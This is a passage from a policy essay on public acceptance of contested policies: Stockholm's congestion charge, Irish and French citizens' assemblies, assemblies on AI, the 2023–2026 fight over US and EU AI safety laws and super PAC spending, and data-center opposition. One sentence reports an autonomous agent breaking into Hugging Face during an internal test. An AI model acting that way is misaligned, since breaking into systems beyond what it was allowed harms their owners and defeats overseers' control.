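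The simplest explanation for the change is that people saw the charge work. Traffic across the boundary fell by 22 per cent during the trial, then almost returned to its old level when the trial ended in July, so residents could compare the city with and without the charge just before they voted. Eliasson also says people found the charge less bad than they had feared.

But people may not have weighed the evidence as deliberately as that suggests. Eliasson (2014) found in *The role of attitude structures, direct experience and reframing* that they greatly underestimated how much their own behaviour and opinions had changed. They left out about three quarters of the drop in car trips when describing their own behaviour. He also considers reframing, a change in what people take an issue to be about. Before the trial, opponents had linked the charge to taxes, inequality and interference by the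 national government. *The Stockholm congestion charges*, a review of the first five years, found that later support depended on general environmental and political attitudes as well as on the effects on traffic.

A trial also seems to help by postponing the vote. Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* points out that Edinburgh held its referendum before introducing a charge, and a clear majority rejected it. The group campaigns for such charges, and two cities are too few to settle the matter. In Ontario, however, people living near wind turbines punished the government even where the turbines were already running. Stockholm's drivers got quicker journeys for their money, while the turbines' neighbours got little they could notice.

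### When low demand did no harm

Low public demand did little harm to the Nunn-Lugar programme because no organised American group stood to lose much from it. American contractors did some of the work, so they had an interest in keeping it going. Both parties had voted for the programme, so neither could easily use it against the other. The work was also difficult to undo, because a later Congress could cut the budget but could not restore missiles that engineers had already cut up.

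Britain's climate law had cross-party support and few visible costs in its early years, but Parliament must approve a new carbon budget every five years, and each one gives opponents another chance to fight the law. A policy that needs repeated approval therefore has to gain supporters before households bear its costs. Stockholm's congestion charge gained them by letting people experience the benefits almost as soon as they began to pay.

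There is also a democratic objection to relying on voters' inattention. Culpepper argues that voters can influence governments only when governments believe voters are paying attention, and that people learn from the news what to watch. Officials who deliberately keep a risk policy out of the news weaken voters' check on them and on any company that wants the policy quietly changed. They also give citizens no say in whether the risk justifies the policy's cost.

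Defenders can fairly reply that nobody has time to follow every issue and that people elect representatives to do it for them. That justifies decisions made openly, such as Nunn-Lugar, which the Senate debated publicly and Byrd explained to his constituents, but not a policy that would fail if voters heard an honest account of it. In Stockholm, politicians began by breaking a promise but then let the city's residents vote on the congestion charge, accepting that it might lose, as a similar charge did in Edinburgh. The charge's former opponents kept it when they took power.

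## Citizens' assemblies in Ireland and France

Stockholm's residents voted on the congestion charge after they had lived with it. A citizens' assembly involves the public before the government has settled on a policy, but it includes very few people, perhaps 100 or 150 residents chosen by lot. They hear evidence, deliberate and recommend what the government should do. Ireland held an assembly on abortion before voting to legalise it, and France called one on climate change after the fuel-tax protests. Supporters hope that everyone else will accept a hard decision more readily if people like themselves have worked on it.

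### From the lottery to the decision

The lottery is less random than it sounds, because most people who receive an invitation decline it. Suppose organisers write to 10,000 people, half of whom are interested in politics. If 8 per cent of the interested half and 2 per cent of the others accept, the volunteers are:

5,000 × 0.08 = 400 people interested in politics

5,000 × 0.02 = 100 people not interested in politics

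A draw from these volunteers would fill about four fifths of the seats with people interested in politics. Organisers usually adjust the draw so that members match the population in age, sex and region, but this does not correct for interest or opinion. Farrell, Suiter and Cunningham note that Britain's climate assembly of 2019–20 also selected members partly by their attitudes to climate change.

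Members of a citizens' assembly typically meet over several weekends. Experts and campaigners present evidence and answer questions, trained facilitators lead discussions in small groups, and members vote on recommendations. A government, a parliament or the voters then decide what to do with them. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) cites OECD figures for 55 assemblies and similar panels. Governments carried out all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in about 50% and none in about 10%.

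### Ireland's vote on abortion

From 1983 Ireland's constitution gave a foetus and a pregnant woman an equal right to life, so abortion was illegal in almost all circumstances. Party leaders avoided the subject for years because it divided their own members. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge. The government had to respond to each recommendation but did not have to accept any. Unlike an earlier Irish convention, the assembly included no politicians. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of such projects, their exclusion was probably part of the bargain that put abortion on the agenda.

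The members spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017, then voted by secret ballot. Eighty-seven per cent opposed keeping the constitutional clause unchanged, and 56 per cent wanted to replace it rather than just delete it. They also voted 64 to 36 per cent to allow abortion without restriction in early pregnancy, as the Gazette, a British newspaper, reported. Many politicians and journalists had expected a more cautious result.

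A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations and, in December 2017, supported abortion on request up to 12 weeks. It rejected some of the assembly's grounds for later abortions, including social and economic reasons. The government published an outline of the new law before the referendum, so voters could see what would follow a yes vote. On 25 May 2018, 66.4 per cent voted yes on a turnout of 64 per cent, according to Ipsos MRBI's *Eighth Amendment Referendum* (2018).

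The similarity between 64 and 66.4 per cent is weak evidence that the assembly mirrored the public. Even a random sample of its size has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the members had studied the subject for months. The result also does not show that the assembly changed voters' minds, since polls had found majorities for some liberalisation before it met. Exit polls suggested that many people had decided before the official campaign began, and that stories of women who had suffered under the law influenced them more than the campaign debate did.

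*The death of conservative Ireland?* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) used an exit poll to explain the vote and found that age and long-standing social divisions mattered most. Voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote yes, but people who already wanted change may have paid more attention to it. The assembly probably had more influence on politicians than on voters. It gave politicians a detailed proposal and evidence that ordinary people who had heard both sides would support a bigger change than party leaders had thought safe.

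### The referendums that failed

Irish voters have also rejected changes that began in an assembly. In May 2015, 73 per cent voted against the earlier convention's proposal to let people under 35 run for president. On the same day, voters approved same-sex marriage, which the convention had also recommended, by 62 to 38 per cent.

A larger defeat came on 8 March 2024, when voters rejected two constitutional amendments that the government had proposed with support from all the largest parties. The amendments followed an assembly on gender equality, which had recommended replacing a clause about women's "life within the home" and extending the constitution's protection of the family beyond married couples. On a turnout of only 44 per cent, 68 per cent voted against the amendment on the family and 74 per cent against the one on care.

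But the amendments put to voters differed from the assembly's own proposals. The assembly had wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government's text said that the state would "strive" to support care within families, which some disability campaigners opposed as too weak. The other amendment referred to "durable relationships", and ministers struggled to explain which relationships would count. Voters may have disliked the assembly's aims, the government's wording or the government itself. Whatever their reasons, the assembly's role in starting the process was not enough to win their approval. In the 2018 vote, the question was clearer, a plan for the law had been published, and public opinion was already moving towards change.

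### The French convention and its promise

The Irish members had mostly chosen between options, whereas the members of France's Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat had to write a programme. According to CESE, the state advisory council that organised the convention, they had to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". The 150 members met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and, with help from technical and legal experts, produced 149 proposals on transport, housing, food, work and consumption.

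The members did not propose restarting the carbon tax increases that had set off the protests. Berghmans (2024), of the French institute IDDRI, lists as one of their main messages that a carbon tax alone is unfair unless other conditions are met. Respondents told Douenne and Fabre something similar during the protests, so in this respect the members did resemble the wider public.

Members of the French convention approved its final report with 95 per cent of the valid votes (Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, 2020). They were more divided over lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h, which 60 per cent supported (Bürgerrat, *Climate Assembly adopts recommendations*). *Deliberating on Climate Action*, written by researchers who watched the debates, reports that the organisers' strong emphasis on consensus left little room for dissent. The 95 per cent vote may therefore hide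 disagreements that would matter later, when particular people had to bear the burden of the measures.

Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or into regulations. On 29 June 2020 he told the members that he accepted 146 of them. The three he refused were the lower speed limit, a levy on large dividends and a change to the constitution's preamble. His government then weakened some of the proposals he had accepted. The members had wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train or other low-carbon alternative took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half, which affected only a few routes. Macron also promised a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution's first article, but dropped it in 2021 because the two houses of parliament could not agree on a text.

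In *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, the political scientist Dimitri Courant (2021) says the state made a promise it could not keep. A president can send a bill to parliament unchanged, but legislators can amend it. Macron could have made and kept a promise to answer every proposal in public and give reasons for each refusal.

### What became law

Estimates of how much the government adopted differ widely.

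| Count | Done, or done as proposed | Modified or under way | Rejected or not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, early 2021 | 75 measures | 71 measures | 3 measures |
| Courant, 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The government's figures come from Natura Sciences, a French environmental news site, and predate parliament's debate on the main climate bill. Campaigners disputed them. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* lists a dozen measures that ministers counted as partly or fully implemented but had left out of the budget bill where they belonged.

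The most recent independent count is by Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*. It is more favourable than Courant's, partly because some measures had four more years to pass, and perhaps because researchers differ on when a proposal counts as modified rather than rejected. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed proposals than to vague ones. They also found that some measures were not part of the political debate until the convention raised them.

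In February 2021, when the bill was ready for parliament, the members rated the government's response on a scale from 0 to 10. They gave it an average of 3.3 for how it had taken their proposals into account and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring France closer to the 2030 target. They gave citizens' conventions 7.7 as a way of improving democracy.

No revolt on the scale of the yellow vests followed the law of August 2021, but the convention did not prevent opposition to parts of the law. It required more cities to create low-emission zones, which keep out the most polluting vehicles. Opponents said the zones punished people who could not afford a newer car, and in 2025 the lower house of parliament voted to abolish them.

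### People who did not take part

Members of an assembly often come to trust the process, but a government facing a backlash needs the trust of the millions who did not take part. Researchers have used invented news stories and fictional decisions to test whether an assembly can win it.

In the Belgian experiment by Van Dijk and Lefevere, 3,102 people read articles about how the Flemish government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions the government decided alone. In others it first asked 50 randomly chosen citizens, who recommended two measures. The government then adopted both, one or neither.

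Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, ran a harder test on 1,309 Irish people. They asked each person's opinion of a universal basic income, a weekly payment from the state to every adult, then described a decision that went against that opinion. Some read that an assembly had recommended the decision, others that an assembly had agreed with them but been overruled, and others that there had been no assembly.

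The table shows how the average rating differed from that of people who read about a decision without an assembly.

| What happened to the advice | Rating | Belgium (1 to 7) | Ireland (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | Fairness of the process | +0.64 | +0.96 |
| Followed | Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | +0.58 |
| Ignored | Fairness of the process | −0.64 | +0.45 |
| Ignored | Willingness to accept the decision | −0.53 | +0.14 (may be chance) |

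People in both countries accepted decisions somewhat more readily when the government had followed an assembly's advice. In Ireland, even people who disliked the outcome did so, and the increase was mainly among those with little trust in politicians. A referendum had a larger effect than an assembly, raising the Irish fairness rating by about 1.5 points and acceptance by about 1.2.

The experiments found different effects when an assembly's advice was ignored. In Belgium, ignoring it left general trust in the government 0.24 points lower than having no panel. The Irish experiment did not measure trust in the government, but it found no harm to perceived fairness or acceptance, whether parliament or the voters had overruled the assembly. One possible reason is that Irish people had seen governments accept some assembly proposals and drop others, while Flemish people had less experience of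 assemblies and may have taken the invitation as a promise. The Irish experiment also included only people on the losing side, and those the assembly had agreed with could at least feel that someone had listened to them.

Governments usually adopt only part of an assembly's advice. In Belgium, partial adoption also did slightly worse than having no panel, by 0.15 to 0.32 points. Van Dijk and Lefevere treat that result as exploratory, and their volunteers were older, better educated and more interested in politics than the Flemish population. Still, it suggests that a government that plans to adopt only some of an assembly's recommendations should say so at the start.

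These experiments also told every participant about the assembly, which no government can do. About two thirds of Irish voters had heard of the 2016–2018 assembly, according to a survey that Germann and colleagues cite. If the others were unaffected, the gain in fairness across all voters would be about two thirds of the experimental figure:

0.96 × 2/3 = 0.64 points

Awareness can be lower elsewhere. More than 40 per cent of Germans had never heard of climate assemblies, according to research cited in *Climate change assemblies as spaces for the potential mitigation of climate policy* (Suiter, Saude and McNally, 2025). In the paper's own experiment, 5,556 people in five European countries rated claims, such as that climate policies are harmful, before and after some of them read about a fictional climate assembly. Reading about it made little difference to most people but had a larger effect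 on some sceptics. Hearing of an assembly may therefore make a decision seem fairer without changing what people believe about the policy. *How minipublics can help democracy* (Van Dijk, Pow and Marien) reports that outsiders are also more supportive when they see the members as "people like them".

None of the experiments imposed a real cost on anyone, so a person who accepts a fictional decision in a survey may still join a blockade when they have to pay for a real one.

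### Assemblies on AI

Organisers have begun to use similar panels for artificial intelligence (AI), but mostly without a government commitment to act on the results. Between September and December 2024 an Irish patients' organisation, IPPOSI, convened a jury of 24 people on AI in health care. The jury called for strong legislation and regulation to ensure that health services use AI ethically, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In November 2025 a university-run assembly of 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland agreed on 20 proposals about AI, which EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out alongside a survey of 734 residents. Both panels' organisers were outside government, so they could not require ministers to reply.

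Companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. The participants worked online and did not hear evidence or deliberate as an assembly does. The company was free to decide what to do with their rules.

Several bodies now want governments to hold a full citizens' assembly on AI. An Irish parliamentary committee included one among the 85 recommendations in its first report on AI, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and repeated the call in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a similar proposal that came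 out of a one-day meeting of 99 people in Edinburgh that spring. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, has outlined five possible designs for such assemblies, including one that would review the results of AI summits and scientific reports.

The wider public shows less sign of asking for this. A British petition for a citizens' assembly on AI with binding recommendations closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. Most people probably never saw the petition, so the low count is better evidence of poor publicity than of opposition.

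The process can also be too slow for AI policy. Nearly two years passed between the French convention's first session and the climate law, and AI models can change a great deal in that time. An assembly is therefore better suited to questions that stay relevant for years, such as how much risk is acceptable and who should pay for safety, than to technical limits on particular models. One way to connect its answers to a decision is Ireland's approach to its 2016 assembly, in which the government had to respond to each recommendation and a parliamentary committee had to examine them.

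## The campaign against AI safety laws, 2023 to 2026

While citizens' assemblies on AI remained mostly proposals, legislatures were writing rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. From 2023, AI companies, their investors and sympathetic governments tried to weaken, delay or override those rules. They were most successful in negotiations that few voters followed. Their plan to stop American states from regulating AI did badly once it became widely known, and by the end of 2026 the leading bill in Congress was moving in the states' favour.

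### Brussels and Sacramento

The European Commission designed the AI Act in 2021 mainly to regulate uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for companies that built general-purpose models, regardless of how customers used them. In November 2023, with negotiations almost finished, France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted these companies to follow codes of conduct instead, and argued that the law should govern applications rather than the underlying technology. Two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against binding rules, which they said would stop European firms from catching up with American ones.

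The December compromise kept the duties but applied the heaviest only to the models trained with the most computing power. Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed politicians who had defended Mistral as Europe's alternative to the American companies.

In California, state senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic misuse, and let the state sue them if they didn't and serious harm followed. OpenAI argued that such rules belonged with the federal government. Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the threat of lawsuits would discourage companies from releasing models that start-ups and universities could freely modify. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version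 (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Rogelberg reports that Newsom feared it would stifle innovation and thought it too broad. In his veto message, Newsom also criticised it as too narrow because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

### The ten-year moratorium

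In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to share their safety test results with the government. Republicans called the order a hindrance to innovation in their 2024 platform, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. No mass protest had demanded the revocation. A president can issue an executive order, or revoke a predecessor's, without a vote in Congress.

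With the federal rules gone, the industry turned its attention to state laws and sought *preemption*, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it. Senator Ted Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China.

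Opposition grew quickly once people noticed the clause. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to losing their powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect laws on children's safety and musicians' voices. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That count overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed and defeat became certain. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

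### State laws and Trump's order

California and New York then passed milder laws than SB 1047. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, required AI developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents. Trade groups still opposed it, mainly because they wanted a single national rule, but Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto of SB 1047. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, co-written by Assemblyman Alex Bores, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

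Trump tried to block state AI laws by executive order after Congress had refused to do so. Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order did not noticeably deter the states. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before, and Illinois passed a frontier safety bill almost unanimously, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

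Pressure on individual states worked better. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination by systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and the legislature later postponed it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. Butler's group said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements.

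In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia's frontier AI safety bill cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. Fiefia went on to beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

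European companies also won a delay. In July 2025 more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They said the rules were unclear and overlapping, and officials had not finished the technical standards companies needed to comply. Critics feared a delay would lead to weaker rules. The EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. Most of these duties had been due in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the change to 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The duties for general-purpose models, which France, Germany and Italy had resisted in 2023, had already taken effect.

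### Floor or ceiling

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that combined federal safety duties with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI models. Software trade groups supported it. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the union federation AFL-CIO and many consumer groups opposed it. Opponents also included 203 state lawmakers from 42 states. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws made it worse than no law.

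Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the safety part as the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the clause was aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. The consumer group Public Knowledge now backed the bill. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, objected that preemption would begin at once and never expire, while the private auditors meant to replace state oversight would take years to set up.

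On 19 November, two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws stronger than the federal one. Suppose the federal law gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident, while one state allowed 3 days and another allowed 30. If the federal rule were a ceiling, the 15-day limit would apply everywhere. If it were a floor, as Trahan proposed, the first state could keep its 3-day limit, and the 15-day limit would replace only the 30-day one.

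Trahan had published only a summary of the changes, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to them. Even this partial move reversed the direction of the previous 18 months, when each proposal in Congress would have given states less freedom than they already had.

### The case against the laws

The opponents' most practical argument is that AI rules differ from state to state. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate at which CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, said that some laws require online services to verify users'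 ages while others restrict collecting the personal data needed to do so. Companies can handle differing deadlines by meeting the strictest one everywhere, but that approach doesn't work when rules contradict each other.

His example comes from child safety, however, and very few of the 131 laws concern frontier models. The frontier laws resemble one another because New York and Illinois borrowed from California. Even the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, who wants stronger safety rules, called a patchwork of state laws "not ideal" in Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). He thinks states are justified in acting until Congress sets a reasonable standard, so much of the dispute is about how strict a national rule should be.

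Schruers also says that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, and that some might withdraw from states whose rules are difficult to follow. This is a good argument against laws like Colorado's original act, which applied to ordinary employers and lenders that use AI. It is weaker against frontier laws, which apply to companies that train enormous models and place their main duties on those with revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Small firms could still suffer indirectly if a large developer stopped releasing models they build on.

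The strength of the argument about China depends on how much a rule slows companies down. Representative Erin Houchin, who co-sponsored the June draft, warned against regulating "ourselves into falling behind China", in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Writing a safety plan is unlikely to delay a company that spends billions on a model. An order to suspend the model for 90 days, which the FRONTIER Act would allow in an emergency, could delay it much more. The argument applies equally to federal and state duties, so it supports light rules rather than preemption in particular.

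In 2023 and 2024, opponents could fairly say that legislators were regulating harms that nobody had seen. That claim has weakened for cyberattacks. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump officials after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its hacking abilities in April 2026. The officials had dismissed such risks for months. In July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. The breach fell far short of the 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage that the FRONTIER Act defines as a catastrophe. There is still no comparable evidence for an AI-made biological weapon.

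Early rules can also use the wrong measure of risk. Newsom's worry about small models was reasonable, because a law that relies on training cost could miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Fiefia said of the proposed freeze on state laws that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His remark applies equally to a safety law with a fixed technical threshold.

### Leading the Future and Public First

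In August 2025 some of the opponents turned from lobbying to elections and set up Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates. The network favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors.

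Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which spent heavily against candidates hostile to the industry in 2024 and gave money to friendly ones in both parties. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians that they should expect to become targets if they write AI rules without the industry's input.

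A rival network, Public First, followed within months to support candidates who favour stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and the company gave $20 million to Public First's affiliated nonprofit in February 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections. A restricted gift can still free other money for campaigning. *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) reports that the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to a super PAC backing Bores in the second quarter of 2026.

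Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome as well as a stated concern for safety. It competes with OpenAI, and rules that match what it already does would cost it less than they would cost rivals that do less. Molly White, a researcher who tracks the spending, told Michigan Public in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the two companies. But the laws would bind Anthropic too. Public First co-founder Brad Carson is also president of ARI, the group that criticised the FRONTIER Act.

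The published totals differ because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rogelberg, June | AI-related super PACs on both sides, 2026 elections so far | Over $50 million |
| Sledge, October | The two networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |
| Stan, November | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats, whole campaign | $79 million |
| NDTV Profit, November | Leading the Future, midterms | At least $54 million |
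| NDTV Profit, November | Public First, midterms, by its own figures | Over $63 million |

The last two figures add up to $117 million, which is $38 million more than Stan's total for congressional seats. Public First's own figure may include state races or general advertising, which Stan's total would leave out. Leading the Future's money is harder to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, says the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group believes this broke disclosure rules.

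### The Bores primary

Much of the money went to the June 2026 Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Bores was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Rogelberg puts support from all the pro-safety super PACs at $19 million, which brings the total for both sides to $27 million. Sledge, using federal records, counts $21.3 million from the two main networks.

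Political Bytes (2026) found that ads from AI super PACs rarely mentioned AI and relied on issues voters cared about more, such as immigration and health care. One attack on Bores was that he had worked for the data company Palantir, according to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post by one of his supporters. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's backers, NOTUS reports in *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*.

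Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote. The result was poor for Public First, but it is doubtful that Leading the Future gained much. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and told the AI companies in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from them. He was also expected to win and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and came within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is an ally of Bores, and the $15 million or more spent on advertising in support of Bores could also explain the rise.

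### The November results

After the primary, both networks largely withdrew from close races. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The exception was South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in the final weeks. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points.

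NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These rates are weak evidence of influence, because a super PAC can raise its success rate by giving small sums to people who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, which claimed success in about 92 per cent of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

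Candidates may also reject the policies their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. The winning candidates Public First backed included Wiener, who will take Pelosi's House seat, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress, but mainly for reasons other than AI. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses midterms, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The result also doesn't guarantee a safety law. The Democrats will have 56 senators, so they need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. Leading the Future and its allies only need to block a bill, and the group's spokesman, Jesse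 Hunt, drew attention to the 60-vote rule after the election.

### Backlash or ordinary lobbying

Most of the campaign against AI safety laws was ordinary industry opposition. The opponents were company executives, investors and trade groups, along with officials who shared their views, and they used letters, lawsuits and private meetings. The wider public did not join them. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey cited by Hendrix, 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

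The campaign is better described as counter-mobilization than as backlash. It was determined but had little public anger behind it, as Patashnik's conditions predict for a rule that burdens a few well-organised firms. With over $100 million and a named legislator as its main target, Leading the Future was more unusual and conspicuous than routine lobbying. But a few very rich donors supplied most of its money, and it aimed to deter future laws as much as to reverse existing ones.

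The moratorium on state laws, by contrast, did provoke something like a backlash. Within weeks, governors, attorneys general and state legislators from both parties objected to the clause, which some members of Congress had not noticed when they voted for it. These state officials were defending their own powers as well as AI safety. The moratorium itself ran ahead of the public, because it meant less regulation than most people wanted.

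Culpepper's account of quiet politics fits the pattern of wins and losses fairly well. The companies gained most in Colorado's rewrite, Utah's Senate committees and the EU's technical timetable. SB 1047 is a partial exception because its opponents won after a loud public argument, though the decision rested with one governor.

### Did the money make voters care more about AI?

Bores says the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Before the primary, Fortune (2026) also wrote that the attacks seemed to help him, because he could present himself as the candidate who would regulate a technology many people feared. News reports about AI billionaires trying to buy a seat probably reached more people than any argument about the RAISE Act would have.

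There is little evidence that this changed voters' priorities. Just after the primary, Rogelberg reported a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. The two results are not comparable, because the first survey ranked AI against other issues and the second asked voters to rate AI and data centres together. Concern also grew for reasons unrelated to campaign money, including the spread of data centres and a series of AI-enabled hacks.

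Nobody appears to have compared how voters' priorities changed in districts with heavy spending and in similar districts with none. The spending's effect on the industry's own side is easier to see. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October, Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

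## Data centers, and what AI rules cost ordinary people

The super PACs fought over laws on frontier models, but most public anger about AI in 2026 was directed at data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run those models. Voters turned against data centers almost everywhere they had the chance. Frontier safety laws have not provoked a similar backlash, and they cost the average person almost nothing. That could change if governments adopt stricter measures.

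### Why people oppose data centers

Surveys by Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, found that the share of Americans who opposed a data center in their community rose from 32 per cent in December 2025 to 58 per cent in September 2026 (Boudreau, 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*). Strong opposition rose from 17 to 36 per cent. Most supporters of each party were opposed.

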